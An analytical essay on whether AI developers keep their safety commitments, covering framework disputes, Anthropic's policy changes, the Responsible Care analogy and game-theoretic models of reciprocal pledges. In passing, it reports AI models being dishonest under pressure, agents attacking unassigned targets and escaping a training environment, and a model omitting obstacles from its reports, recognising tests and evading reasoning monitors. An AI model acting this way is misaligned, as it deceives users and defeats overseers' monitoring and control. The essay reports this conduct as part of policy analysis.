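xAI's framework of August 2025 contained an unusually exact promise. The company undertook not to deploy a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test that checks whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure. One week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, a programming model, and reported a dishonesty rate of 71.9%. The LessWrong post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* quotes the company's reasons. xAI wrote that the model had weaker dual-use abilities than Grok 4, meaning abilities with both harmless and harmful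 uses, and that it did not expect people to use a coding model as a general assistant.

xAI made a clear promise and published the evidence that it had broken it, but decided that the limit did not apply. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Brittney Gallagher of the Midas Project objects that dishonesty is arguably more dangerous in a model that acts on a computer by itself. Gallagher also reports that xAI's later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%, just inside the limit. The company may have begun to take its limit seriously, or it may only have tuned the model to pass.

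OpenAI had a similar dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model it released in February 2026 and the first it classed as having "High" capability in cybersecurity. Gallagher read OpenAI's framework as requiring safeguards against misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend) at that level. OpenAI answered that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant those safeguards only for models that could also act autonomously for long periods, an ability it had no robust way to measure. Two outside critics, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, read the text and found no ambiguity. Nobody had the authority to settle the matter before the model went on sale, and the consequence for OpenAI was an argument among specialists.

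Google's case that month was about what counts as a new model. Google had promised new evaluations whenever an update materially improved performance. On 12 February it released a new version of Gemini 3's "Deep Think" mode, which scored 84.6% on a test of abstract reasoning where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. When the Midas Project asked for new risk evaluations, a spokesperson replied that the mode ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations applied. The spokesperson later said that further tests by Google had confirmed that the model was safe to launch. A week after the release, Google launched Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card, and Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on the new model all along. If she is right, users had a new frontier model for seven days while Google referred questioners to tests of the old one. Google has not confirmed this, and the Midas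 Project could only infer a breach from the timing and the scores. It would be even harder for outsiders to check whether a company that announces a pause in training has stopped.

Anthropic had promised to pause if a model crossed certain thresholds without adequate safeguards. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the company's original safety framework, said this created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities" (quoted by Gallagher). He did not think that Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements as a result, but his account suggests that a strict promise backed by a severe reputational penalty could distort test results without delaying the release. The company chooses and runs the test, and the more it would lose by crossing a threshold, the more it gains from a result just below it.

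Companies can also withdraw a promise. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, and by July reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) had found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or abandoned theirs. Some of these companies cited what their competitors were doing. A company that changes its promise publicly avoids being accused of breaking it, but may still lose some of its reputation for backing down.

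Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, which investigated these cases and exists to find broken promises, so her selection leans towards failures. It leaves out releases that companies quietly delayed to satisfy their own rules.

### Staff, customers and investors

Employees have the most leverage, because AI companies compete hard for a small number of researchers. After OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless he returned. The board reinstated him within days. The employees were not defending a safety norm, however. The directors they opposed had a legal duty to put the company's mission before its profits, and many employees held shares that would have lost value if the company had fallen apart.

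Resignations over safety have had less visible effects. Jan Leike, a prominent researcher who led an OpenAI team working on the control of future systems, left in May 2024, two days after the launch of GPT-4o. He wrote that safety had taken second place to "shiny products". He joined Anthropic, a competitor, the same month, which is consistent with Amodei's argument about recruits. OpenAI did not withdraw or restrict GPT-4o in response. Each such resignation also leaves fewer people inside the company who would object to the next release.

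Journalists and former employees did get OpenAI to stop asking departing staff that month to sign very restrictive agreements not to criticize it. OpenAI later published its whistleblowing policy in full. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) found that no other company it assessed had done so, and that OpenAI had acted only after the press exposed the clauses. Here the breach was visible, and OpenAI had wronged employees, whom it needed. The breach was also easy to correct, because OpenAI did not have to delay a product.

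Customers can make a company change a decision quickly when their own interests are at stake. When OpenAI replaced the older models in ChatGPT with GPT-5 in August 2025, many users complained about losing GPT-4o, and OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers within days. No comparable customer protest followed the missing report on Grok 4 or any of the other late or missing reports. This fits the expectation that buyers will do little about a danger that they cannot judge and that mostly threatens other people. Business customers with lawyers and security teams may be more demanding, but their contracts are private and there is hardly any public evidence either way.

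Investors may instead push companies toward release. Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht argued in July 2024, in a passage that Gallagher quotes, that companies will discard their safety policies "once they become inconvenient". They reason that the people who pay for billion-dollar training runs will not tolerate promises that reduce their returns, so even a company founded on concern about safety has to behave like the others to stay at the frontier. Anthropic's shares rose when it announced a six-week delay in November 2026. This single price movement has several possible causes and does not refute their argument, but it shows that investors do not always punish a delay.

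The most consistent sign that reputation influences developers is that they published documents after being criticized. Google and xAI produced missing model cards, and OpenAI published its policy. In each case the company changed what it disclosed but did not delay or withdraw a model. Publishing late also suits the company because it ends the criticism with little effort after sales have begun. Some of these documents would have appeared anyway, as Google had said its card would.

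### Public grades

Shared blame is a smaller problem if outsiders can tell careful companies from careless ones. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against catastrophic risks from AI, tries to make this possible with its Safety Index. For the July 2026 edition, seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence gathered up to 3 June. Anthropic received a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) gives the top three scores as 2.66, 2.28 and 2.01, on a scale where an A is worth 4.

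Each of the top three companies received its highest grade from the Future of Life Institute for sharing information and its lowest for existential safety, which concerns plans for keeping very capable systems under human control. Anthropic received a B+ and a D+. Part of this pattern may come from the method, because the index draws mainly on public documents and so favours companies that publish many of them. The pattern would also appear if companies invested more in work that outsiders can see.

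Some companies seem to care about their grades. Cumming (2025) announced in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* that five leading developers had answered the institute's questionnaire for the first time in the winter 2025 edition. In 2026, five of nine answered, while Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not. Those four may care less about their grades, or they may have expected poor ones. The institute's chair, Max Tegmark, told the news site Axios that there had been almost no interest at first and that the survey was already influencing discussions inside the companies. However, he was speaking about his own project, and answering a questionnaire requires very little of a company.

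Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) also points out that several reviewers are prominent advocates with strong concerns about advanced AI. Mistral complained that the method penalizes companies that publish open weights, because their customers add the safety controls themselves. A company can more easily dismiss a bad grade if it can call the reviewers partisan. Their judgements may still be right, but the grade then does less damage to the company's reputation among the people whose opinion it fears.

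xAI fell from fourth place to seventh in this edition while Meta rose from sixth to fourth. The institute credits Meta with a more detailed safety framework, though it also reports that laws in Europe and the United States were pushing companies to write fuller ones. The grades would work as a penalty if customers or recruits used them to choose between companies. So far there is no good measurement of whether they do.

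### Responsible Care

The chemical industry has a longer record of promises without penalties. In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and public trust in chemical companies in general fell. The industry's main trade association in the United States responded at the end of the decade with Responsible Care, a programme of principles and codes on pollution, plant safety and openness towards local communities. Members had to accept the codes to stay in the association, but there was no explicit penalty for then ignoring them.

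The companies faced the same problem as in the five-way split described above. An accident at one company damaged all of them, so each had reason to want the others to be careful but less reason to be careful itself. Responsible Care was an attempt to protect their shared reputation by raising all the companies' standards together.

Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the result in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They took the toxic emissions that American factories must report to the government, weighted each chemical by its toxicity, and compared members with non-members from 1987 to 1996. After allowing for differences such as a factory's size and type of production, they found no sign that members had improved faster, and some results suggested that members had improved more slowly. Companies with well-known names, and those that polluted more than others in their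 line of business, were more likely to take part, and they had the most to gain from being associated with reputable companies.

King and Lenox read this as evidence of opportunism, in which companies joined for the programme's reputation and left the effort to others. The comparison would understate the programme's effect if non-members copied its example, because both groups would then have improved. Still, Responsible Care's supporters had expected shared values, peer pressure and the exchange of good practice to change members' behaviour without formal sanctions, and at least some of that change should have appeared in members' emissions.

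King and Lenox's result is a reason to read the White House scores with caution. Wang and colleagues found that the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, averaged 74%, while the ten other companies averaged 41%. The first seven companies to sign also scored higher than those that signed in September 2023, by 69% to 45%. These gaps may reflect differences that existed before the companies joined or signed. The Forum's members are among the largest developers, with the most staff to write documents and the most reason to court governments, and they may already have been doing what the commitments ask. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' practices were closer to the commitments from the start. King and Lenox could follow the same factories over several years, but the White House study has a single set of scores, so it can't show whether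 membership makes companies keep their promises.

Frontier AI also differs from the chemical industry in ways that should make reputation a stronger constraint. A handful of famous companies make the leading models, and a journalist can test a new one within hours of its launch, while Responsible Care covered a large industry whose factories few people could name. But American law required chemical factories to report their emissions regardless of what they had promised, so researchers could measure their conduct. Wang and colleagues had to rely on what AI companies chose to publish.

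## Reciprocal promises between developers

In the example with two developers, each company chose only once. Frontier developers release new models every few months, so a company that breaks a promise about one model faces the same rivals with the next, and they can punish it by releasing early themselves.

### How repeated releases change the choice

In a repeated version of that example, developers A and B face the same payoffs in every round. They earn 10 each if both wait and 6 each if both release early, while a developer that releases early alone earns 16. Each developer waits until it discovers that the other has released early, and from then on it releases early in every round. Economists call this rule a grim trigger.

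Let δ be the weight A gives to the next round compared with the present one. If δ is 0.9, a profit of 10 in the next round is worth 9 today, and a profit of 10 in the round after that is worth 8.1. If A always waits, its earnings are worth 10/(1 − δ) in total. If A starts releasing early and B takes *k* rounds to find out, A earns 16 in each of those rounds and 6 in every later one. That is worth

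(16 × (1 − δ^*k*) + 6 × δ^*k*) / (1 − δ)

A does at least as well by waiting when this is no more than 10/(1 − δ), which simplifies to

δ^*k* ≥ (16 − 10)/(16 − 6) = 0.6

| Rounds before B discovers the breach (*k*) | Lowest δ at which A waits |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.84 |
| 6 | 0.92 |

Suppose A's discount factor δ is 0.8. Waiting, as A promised, is then worth 50 to A. Breaking the promise is worth 40 if B discovers the breach after one round, so A keeps it. If B takes three rounds to discover the breach, breaking the promise is worth 54.4, so A breaks it.

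Repetition makes it possible for A and B both to wait, but doesn't guarantee that they will. If each expects the other to release early in every round, both will release early, and neither can gain by waiting alone.

### What weakens the threat

Rivals see a public launch on the day it happens, but may not learn for months that a company gave an unfinished model to its own staff or skipped a promised test. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), the company's safety framework, requires a public report on the risks of its models every three to six months. If a round lasts seven weeks, roughly the median time a model has held the top score on Epoch AI's index, a breach disclosed only in a six-monthly report goes undetected for almost four rounds, and δ must be at least 0.87. Even this figure assumes that the company reports its own breach.

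Ordinary impatience matters much less. A company that discounts future profits by 10% a year has a δ of about 0.99 over seven weeks. But δ also falls if developers think one company may pull too far ahead for the others to respond, because later rounds would then not matter. If they see a 10% chance of this in any given round, δ drops to about 0.89, and the threat works only if discovery takes no more than four rounds. If the chance is 40%, the threat fails even when discovery takes one round. Developers that expect a decisive breakthrough soon are therefore the hardest to deter. Amodei thinks models could soon become able to build their successors without human help, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

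A breach can also bring the offender a lasting gain. If A keeps some of the customers it won and earns 8 instead of 6 in each round after B responds, the threshold rises from 0.6 to 0.75. If A earns 10, it does as well after B's response as it would have by waiting, so no amount of patience makes waiting worthwhile.

Cooperation gets harder as the number of developers grows. If each developer has a 95% chance of being patient enough to cooperate, the probability that all of them are is 90% with two developers but only 66% with eight. A developer that punishes a breach by releasing its own model early also takes customers from every company that has kept waiting, and those companies may mistake the punishment for a second breach.

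When punishment is permanent, a single mistake ends cooperation. If there is a 5% risk in each round that A or B wrongly concludes the other has cheated, their cooperation will last 20 rounds on average, or less than three years.

Punishment also harms the public. When B responds to A's early release with its own, the public gets two rushed models instead of one. A shorter punishment would do less damage. With δ at 0.9 and discovery after one round, A gains 6 from a breach and loses 4 in each round of punishment. Two rounds are enough to deter A, since the discounted losses come to 6.84. If discovery takes three rounds, B has to punish for eight rounds. But B also loses 4 in each of those rounds, so once the breach is over, both companies would earn more if B forgave it, and the threat of punishment deters A less if A foresees this.

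### What the companies wrote

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have all put some form of reciprocity in writing. OpenAI did so first, in its April 2018 Charter. The Charter concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Later passages in the companies' safety frameworks deal with rivals' safeguards.

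| Text | Trigger | Consequence | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Charter (2018) | A "value-aligned, safety-conscious project comes close to building AGI before we do" | OpenAI stops competing with the project and starts assisting it | OpenAI, which would settle the details case by case |
| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (February 2025) | Adoption "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols" | Google may hold back safeguards that do little good unless others adopt them | Google |
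| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | A rival releases a highly capable system "without instituting comparable safeguards" | OpenAI may lower its own safeguards | OpenAI's leadership, on advice from an internal safety group |
| Anthropic's policy 3.0 (February 2026), when Anthropic leads | "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model" | Anthropic delays until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk | Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer |
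| Anthropic's policy 3.0, when rivals are careful | "strong evidence" that all competitors with such models can make that argument | Anthropic delays until its safeguards match theirs | The same two officers |

As far as public statements show, none of these companies has acted on any of these passages.

The Charter's promise rewards care, because a careful project that was about to succeed would no longer need to hurry for fear of OpenAI. The Charter gives "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger. But OpenAI would have to judge that a competitor was both ahead and trustworthy, and that judgment would mean giving up its own business. OpenAI made the promise when it was a nonprofit with almost nothing to sell. By June 2026 its best model and Anthropic's had nearly the same score on Epoch AI's index, so OpenAI could plausibly deny that anyone was close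 to AGI "before" it, and the promise could stay in the Charter for years without obliging OpenAI to do anything.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework contains a competitor clause, a passage that lets a developer relax its safeguards if a rival goes ahead without comparable ones. To use the clause, OpenAI must rigorously confirm what the rival has done, publicly acknowledge that it is relaxing its safeguards, judge that doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Google's passage sets no such conditions and does not specify what evidence would satisfy it.

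### Anthropic's old pledge

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in September 2023, before any other company had a framework of this kind. It called its sets of required safeguards AI Safety Levels (ASLs). If a model was about to gain a capability that required a higher level, such as the ability to give real help with a biological weapon, Anthropic had to have the matching safeguards ready or pause development and deployment. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI, quotes the company's description of this as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards.

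A footnote to Anthropic's pledge allowed exceptions. In 2023 it applied only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a "clearly bad actor" was scaling up its models so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. In October 2024 Anthropic widened the footnote to cover any developer that had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without "equivalent" safeguards. In that case Anthropic might lower its own safeguards, while making a serious effort to persuade the US government to act. The pledge was therefore always conditional, but many people read it as binding, and Williams and Freund fault the company for not correcting them.

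Anthropic never paused under the pledge. In May 2025 it activated the third level of safeguards, ASL-3, because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk from chemical and biological weapons was low. These safeguards include classifiers, separate programs that block dangerous requests and answers. Holden Karnofsky, who later led the drafting of version 3.0, believes Anthropic would not have made its models so resistant to misuse without something like the policy. But that same month, just as the ASL-3 security requirement was starting to apply, the company removed theft by sophisticated insiders from what it had to prevent. Anthropic argued, perhaps soundly, that the main danger at this level came from large numbers of people reaching an unguarded model, and that a few dishonest employees would hardly affect this.

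### What replaced it

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Its own plans include keeping protections at least as strong as ASL-3. Its recommendations for the industry include security that could stop most thefts by states, which the old policy had treated as Anthropic's own future obligation. Anthropic says of these recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

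Anthropic replaced the pledge to pause with two kinds of public document. A Frontier Safety Roadmap sets goals that the company grades itself on but does not treat as hard commitments. Risk Reports assess the danger from its models, including some that only staff can use, and explain why the company thinks the benefits justify that danger. If Anthropic goes ahead with a risky model partly because rivals' models already pose similar risks, the report must compare Anthropic's safeguards with theirs and describe what the company has done to encourage regulation. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints some of the directors, must then approve the report.

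The appendix on competitors contains both promises to delay and a weaker promise. If a rival finds a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost, the company will make a "significant effort" to match it, but will not necessarily delay a model to do so.

Under Anthropic's changed policy, a rival's release matters only as evidence about who is ahead and how careful the others are. City AM's *Anthropic ditches AI safety policy to keep up with OpenAI* incorrectly reported that Anthropic would no longer stop developing a dangerous model if a competitor had already released a similar one. The policy has no such trigger. City AM also reported that the company was in a dispute that week with the US Department of Defense over military uses of Claude, but this probably did not cause the policy change, since Karnofsky had been pressing for the change for about a year.

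Anthropic then revised the policy four times by July. In April it added that it "would strongly consider pausing" even in cases the appendix does not cover, and gave the Trust the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports. In May it rewrote the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) kept the triggers for delay but changed the definition of the "highly capable" models they apply to.

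Under the July definition, a model is highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It also qualifies if overall AI progress doubles and automated research is a plausible cause. Anthropic said the threshold would not be met if AI tools were only offsetting a slowdown from other causes. According to The Straits Times, METR found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. That finding appears to compare progress with what would have happened without AI, a comparison Anthropic ruled out in July. The promises to delay may therefore not yet apply to any model.

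### The case for dropping the pledge

Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons in its announcement. Its tests had not shown clearly when a model crossed a threshold. In biology, for example, its models passed most quick tests, so the company could not argue that the risk was low, but a long laboratory trial had not shown that it was high. Anthropic had hoped that reaching a threshold would persuade governments and rivals to act together, but the ambiguous evidence gave them little reason to. US politics had also shifted towards competitiveness and growth. Finally, one company might be unable to build the safeguards for later levels alone. The research organisation RAND had concluded that security against the most capable states was "currently not possible".

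Anthropic also justifies the new policy by arguing that if one developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace, and the careful one will lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic acknowledged that "this situation has not yet arisen", so it dropped the pledge because of a danger it foresaw.

Karnofsky went further in his own defence of the change, saying that he never saw a unilateral pause as one of the main aims of the original idea, which he had worked on with METR in 2023 before joining Anthropic. He wanted companies to work urgently on safeguards, try out rules that governments might later adopt, and reach more agreement about the risks. He accepts that Anthropic gave the impression of a firmer promise. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching the next thresholds within two years, and Karnofsky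 did not believe the company could meet the security requirements in that time without pausing, perhaps for years. In his view, goals that staff believed impossible did not make them work harder and added to the pressure on test results. He also thought that dropping the pledge at the last moment, with a dangerous model ready, would send rivals a worse signal than dropping it earlier.

Karnofsky rejects the comparison with a prisoner's dilemma, the standard name for a game with payoffs like those of A and B. He thinks some companies just behind the frontier would see a rival's pause as an opportunity and would not want to join it. In the example, such a company might earn 5 in each round when everyone waits, because waiting would keep it in third place, and still earn 6 when everyone rushes. It would then cooperate only if δ^*k* ≥ (16 − 5)/(16 − 6) = 1.1. Since δ cannot exceed 1, no threat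 of early releases can restrain this company, which prefers everyone rushing to everyone waiting.

Karnofsky works for Anthropic and wrote much of the policy he was defending. His argument depends on companies he declined to name. But part of it goes against Anthropic's interest, since he agrees that AI safety cannot be left to AI companies.

### Replies from critics

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz credited Anthropic with announcing the change to its pledge before it had to. He still considered the change a broken promise, because people had relied on the old pledge, and he thought it would make trust between AI companies and governments harder to build. This seriously harms a reciprocal norm, because rivals decide whether to wait partly by guessing whether Anthropic will, and its next promise is now a less reliable guide to what it will do.

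In a second post under the same title, thezvi called the new policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments", since Anthropic can change it at any time. This is a little too strong, because the company does promise to delay in two situations. But the board can amend the policy after consulting the Trust, and only has to publish the new text by the day it takes effect. thezvi also cites the policy analyst Peter Wildeford, who argues that if Anthropic does not follow its own recommendations for the industry even while it is ahead, its experiment in governing itself has largely failed. The appendix partly meets this test, but only for highly capable models and only when Anthropic's lead is clear.

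Williams and Freund first disliked the change but came to favour it on balance. They thought a real pause had always been unlikely, and preferred that Anthropic admit this openly rather than make a promise it would not keep. But they also saw that the old pledge had made releasing a model without adequate safeguards more damaging to the company's reputation. A pause would also have been a credible sign of danger, whereas a Risk Report in which the company admits a high risk and justifies the release anyway will attract less attention. They suggested undemanding promises that Anthropic could still have made unconditionally, such as a minimum number of safety staff.

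They also feared that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute found in July that several had done so. However, OpenAI and Google had added provisions about rivals' conduct to their frameworks about a year before version 3.0, so Anthropic may have been following them as much as leading them.

The Roadmap has produced at least one result. In February, Anthropic set a goal of finding ways around its biological and chemical weapons safeguards at least as well as the outsiders it pays to do so. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that it reached this goal with an automated system on 6 October, almost three months early. This supports Karnofsky's view that setting achievable goals gets work done. But Anthropic assessed its own success, and the goal did not require it to delay any model.

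### Whether a competitor clause punishes anyone

In the example, a company that uses its competitor clause to lower its standards also hurts the rival that lowered them first. This weakens critics' otherwise fair objection that the rival suffers nothing. If B releases early while A waits, B earns 16, but if A then uses its clause to release early too, B's earnings fall to 6. B loses this much even if A only wants to protect its own sales.

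A threat deters a rival only if the rival expects it to be carried out. The clauses allow a response but don't require one, and Google's and OpenAI's use the words "may" and "could". Suppose B thinks A will respond with early releases after one round with probability *q*, and will otherwise keep waiting. B then keeps its promise only if δ is at least 0.6/*q*. If *q* is 75%, δ must be at least 0.8, and if *q* is 60% or lower, no amount of patience is enough.

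OpenAI's conditions protect the public but further weaken its clause as a threat. OpenAI must remain more protective than the rival and avoid adding much to the overall risk, so it cannot fully match what the rival has done. Relaxing one of OpenAI's safeguards may also do the rival very little harm. A looser filter on chemistry questions might please a few customers, while launching a model two months sooner could draw many away from the rival. Neither OpenAI's clause nor Google's explains how a careless rival could regain the other company's restraint by improving its conduct, so the rival has little reason to improve.

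An unconditional promise, which corresponds to a *q* of zero, is worse at deterring rivals. If A will wait whatever happens, B earns 16 in every round by releasing early, which leaves A with 2, and only 10 by waiting. A lone unconditional promise can help only in ways the game leaves out, such as alarming governments, attracting staff or showing that a safeguard is practical. Amodei relies on the last two in arguing for a race to the top, which he thinks works best when the careful company is in the lead. Karnofsky doubts that a pause would alarm governments while the evidence of danger is unclear, and thinks most people would see it as a false alarm.

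Whether a pause would give the lead to the least careful developer depends on how long it lasts. If Anthropic had paused for two months in the summer of 2026, OpenAI would have benefited most, and its grade in that year's Safety Index was close to Anthropic's. The companies that failed the index were further behind. A pause of several years, which Karnofsky thought the old policy might have required, would have given them time to catch up, so his argument is much stronger against the old pledge than against short delays.

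Anthropic has since chosen to delay some of its work, though no promise required it to. It put off training its next model, postponed the full internal use of one frontier model and paused the general release of new ones, according to The Straits Times. Amodei said no safety incident had prompted the delay in training, and that the company had used the time to fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. These delays count against the prediction that a company without a binding pledge will never hold back. But Anthropic decides case by case, so rivals cannot count on its restraint or easily make their own depend on it. Amodei also wrote that Anthropic would stop altogether if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely, but nobody outside the company can verify whether it holds that belief.

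Conditional promises also differ in where they start. Under its old policy, Anthropic began with strong safeguards and could lower them if rivals were careless. Under the new one, as Williams and Freund point out, it begins with weaker safeguards and strengthens them if rivals are careful or if it has a clear lead. The two policies might lead to similar conduct if all developers could see what the others were doing, but Anthropic admits that in many cases it "will not have enough information" to tell which situation it is in. The old policy called for restraint in such cases, while the appendix to the new one requires none.

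The starting point matters even more when several companies adopt the same policy. Two developers that copy each other's last move earn 10 each in every round if both begin by waiting, but 6 each if both begin by releasing early, although both would have been willing to wait. To switch to waiting, one of them has to wait first and accept 2 for at least a round, or both have to agree to switch at the same time.

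## The attempt to slow down together in 2026

Between July and December 2026, frontier developers tried two ways to shift from all rushing to all waiting. OpenAI and Anthropic each held back some work without waiting for the other to do the same, and the heads of several companies called for a common slowdown. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all kept releasing models.

### From a conditional offer to a call for pacing

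In June, Anthropic offered to slow down if every rival did the same. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a blog post very critical of the company, calls the offer "a pledge that never has to be kept, because one of them never will". The objection is sound, because the condition lets the least willing company decide for all the others. A company that prefers everyone to rush, like those Karnofsky had in mind, can keep the offer from taking effect by refusing to slow down.

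According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), 1,134 employees of AI developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a letter titled "Pacing the Frontier" in July. Pacing means slowing gains in capability, without stopping development, so that safety work can keep up. When Anthropic described pauses in its own work at the end of August, it mentioned a letter that some of its senior leaders had signed. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that such pauses were a good first step, but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions.

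Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, turned the idea into a plan on 12 September. He wrote that progress had sped up sharply since the summer because AI was helping to build its successors. The agents that broke into Hugging Face had also attacked targets that nobody had given them, and he feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. He said he had seen little sense in a slowdown in 2023 because models were then too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently on their own, so researchers could have learned little about those dangers by studying them. He argued that an extra year or two would now be well spent.

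Amodei's plan has three steps. Each developer would admit embedded evaluators, outside assessors with nearly the same access as an employee. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government help where the law was an obstacle. Democratic governments would then seek agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) points out that evaluators let others check what Anthropic does but do not slow it down, and that the parts of the plan that would slow it all depend on others.

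Altman and Musk backed the essay the same day. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) reports that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, endorsed a version of it within hours. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, welcomed "deliberate pacing". Altman also promised to let independent evaluators into OpenAI. The Free Press Journal's *We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity* reports a longer reply in which he wrote that pacing did not mean stopping. He said OpenAI now writes a safety case, an explicit argument that the work will be safe, before any major run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that it expects to make a model much more capable.

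Governments were less welcoming. Trump called fear of AI a "hoax", according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?*. China's Global Times described the plan as an attempt to curb Chinese AI, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. But on 29 September Trump signed a voluntary accord at the White House with six companies. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* lists them as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. The accord covers internal controls and independent evaluation, so a company could presumably honour it without delaying any model.

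None of the chief executives' endorsements committed a company to hold back a particular model, so a developer could endorse pacing and still release its next model on schedule without breaking its word.

| Company | Statement or restraint | Later releases |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Two-week pause in some model development, summer | GPT-6 Astra, from 3 September |
| Anthropic | Amodei's essay, 12 September | Claude Opus 5.5, 22 September; Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, 9 November |
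| Google | Hassabis's endorsement, September | Four Gemini 4 models by 18 November |
| OpenAI | Altman's endorsement, training pause and shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra, September | GPT-6.2 Astra, 17 November |

### OpenAI's pauses and GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI's summer pause followed the break-in at Hugging Face. The Straits Times' *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra* reports that the company strengthened its safeguards before giving the new model to selected customers on 3 September. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said at the launch that developers must be willing to slow down when they lack confidence in safety. Later that month an agent escaped from OpenAI's closed training environment, and the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models.

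On 28 September, news came that OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), the company was not satisfied with how well the model stayed within its authorization or how it told users what it had done.

GPT-6.2 Astra came out 50 days later, on 17 November. Customers waited two and a half to seven weeks longer for a new Astra model than they would have under the October plan. The new model cost 20% less than GPT-6 Astra, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. By then, OpenAI had cut its models off from the internet and resumed training. Bloomberg calls the pause brief but says it had ended only recently. If it ran from late September to early November, it lasted about six weeks, as long as the delay Anthropic announced later.

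OpenAI justified the release mainly by citing stronger safeguards and monitoring, since its tests did not show a better-behaved model. According to the system card, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI placed the model at its "Critical" level for cybersecurity. It was also the first model the company had released at the "High" level for self-improvement, which concerns how far a model can speed up AI research. In most alignment tests it did about as well as GPT-6 Astra. But it was more likely to leave known obstacles out of reports on its work, showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, and in some tests was better at evading the monitors that read its reasoning.

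The missing obstacles are a particular concern because poor reporting to users was one of the two faults that led OpenAI to hold back GPT-6.1. OpenAI compared the new model with GPT-6, not GPT-6.1, so the new model may still report more honestly than GPT-6.1 did. thezvi credits OpenAI with disclosing these results plainly but doubts that its precautions would be enough in the cases that matter most.

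OpenAI did stop work it wanted to do, but each time it had first found a fault in its own systems. Security problems and an unfinished product explain its pauses at least as well as a norm does. The company was also under legal pressure, since Alabama had opened an investigation into the Hugging Face breach by the time GPT-6 Astra came out.

### Anthropic's releases and delays

Anthropic released Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's essay, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 ten days before its shares began trading on 19 November. On 30 November, Amodei announced that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models. He announced the six-week delay in training the same day, and some reports treated the two as one. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) describes a single six-week delay to the latest model.

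Anthropic is holding back models it could otherwise launch until it improves its misuse classifiers, which it had found were below the standard that more capable models need. It also delayed training a separate model that does not exist yet. Pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns its basic abilities from data, will start in January instead of November.

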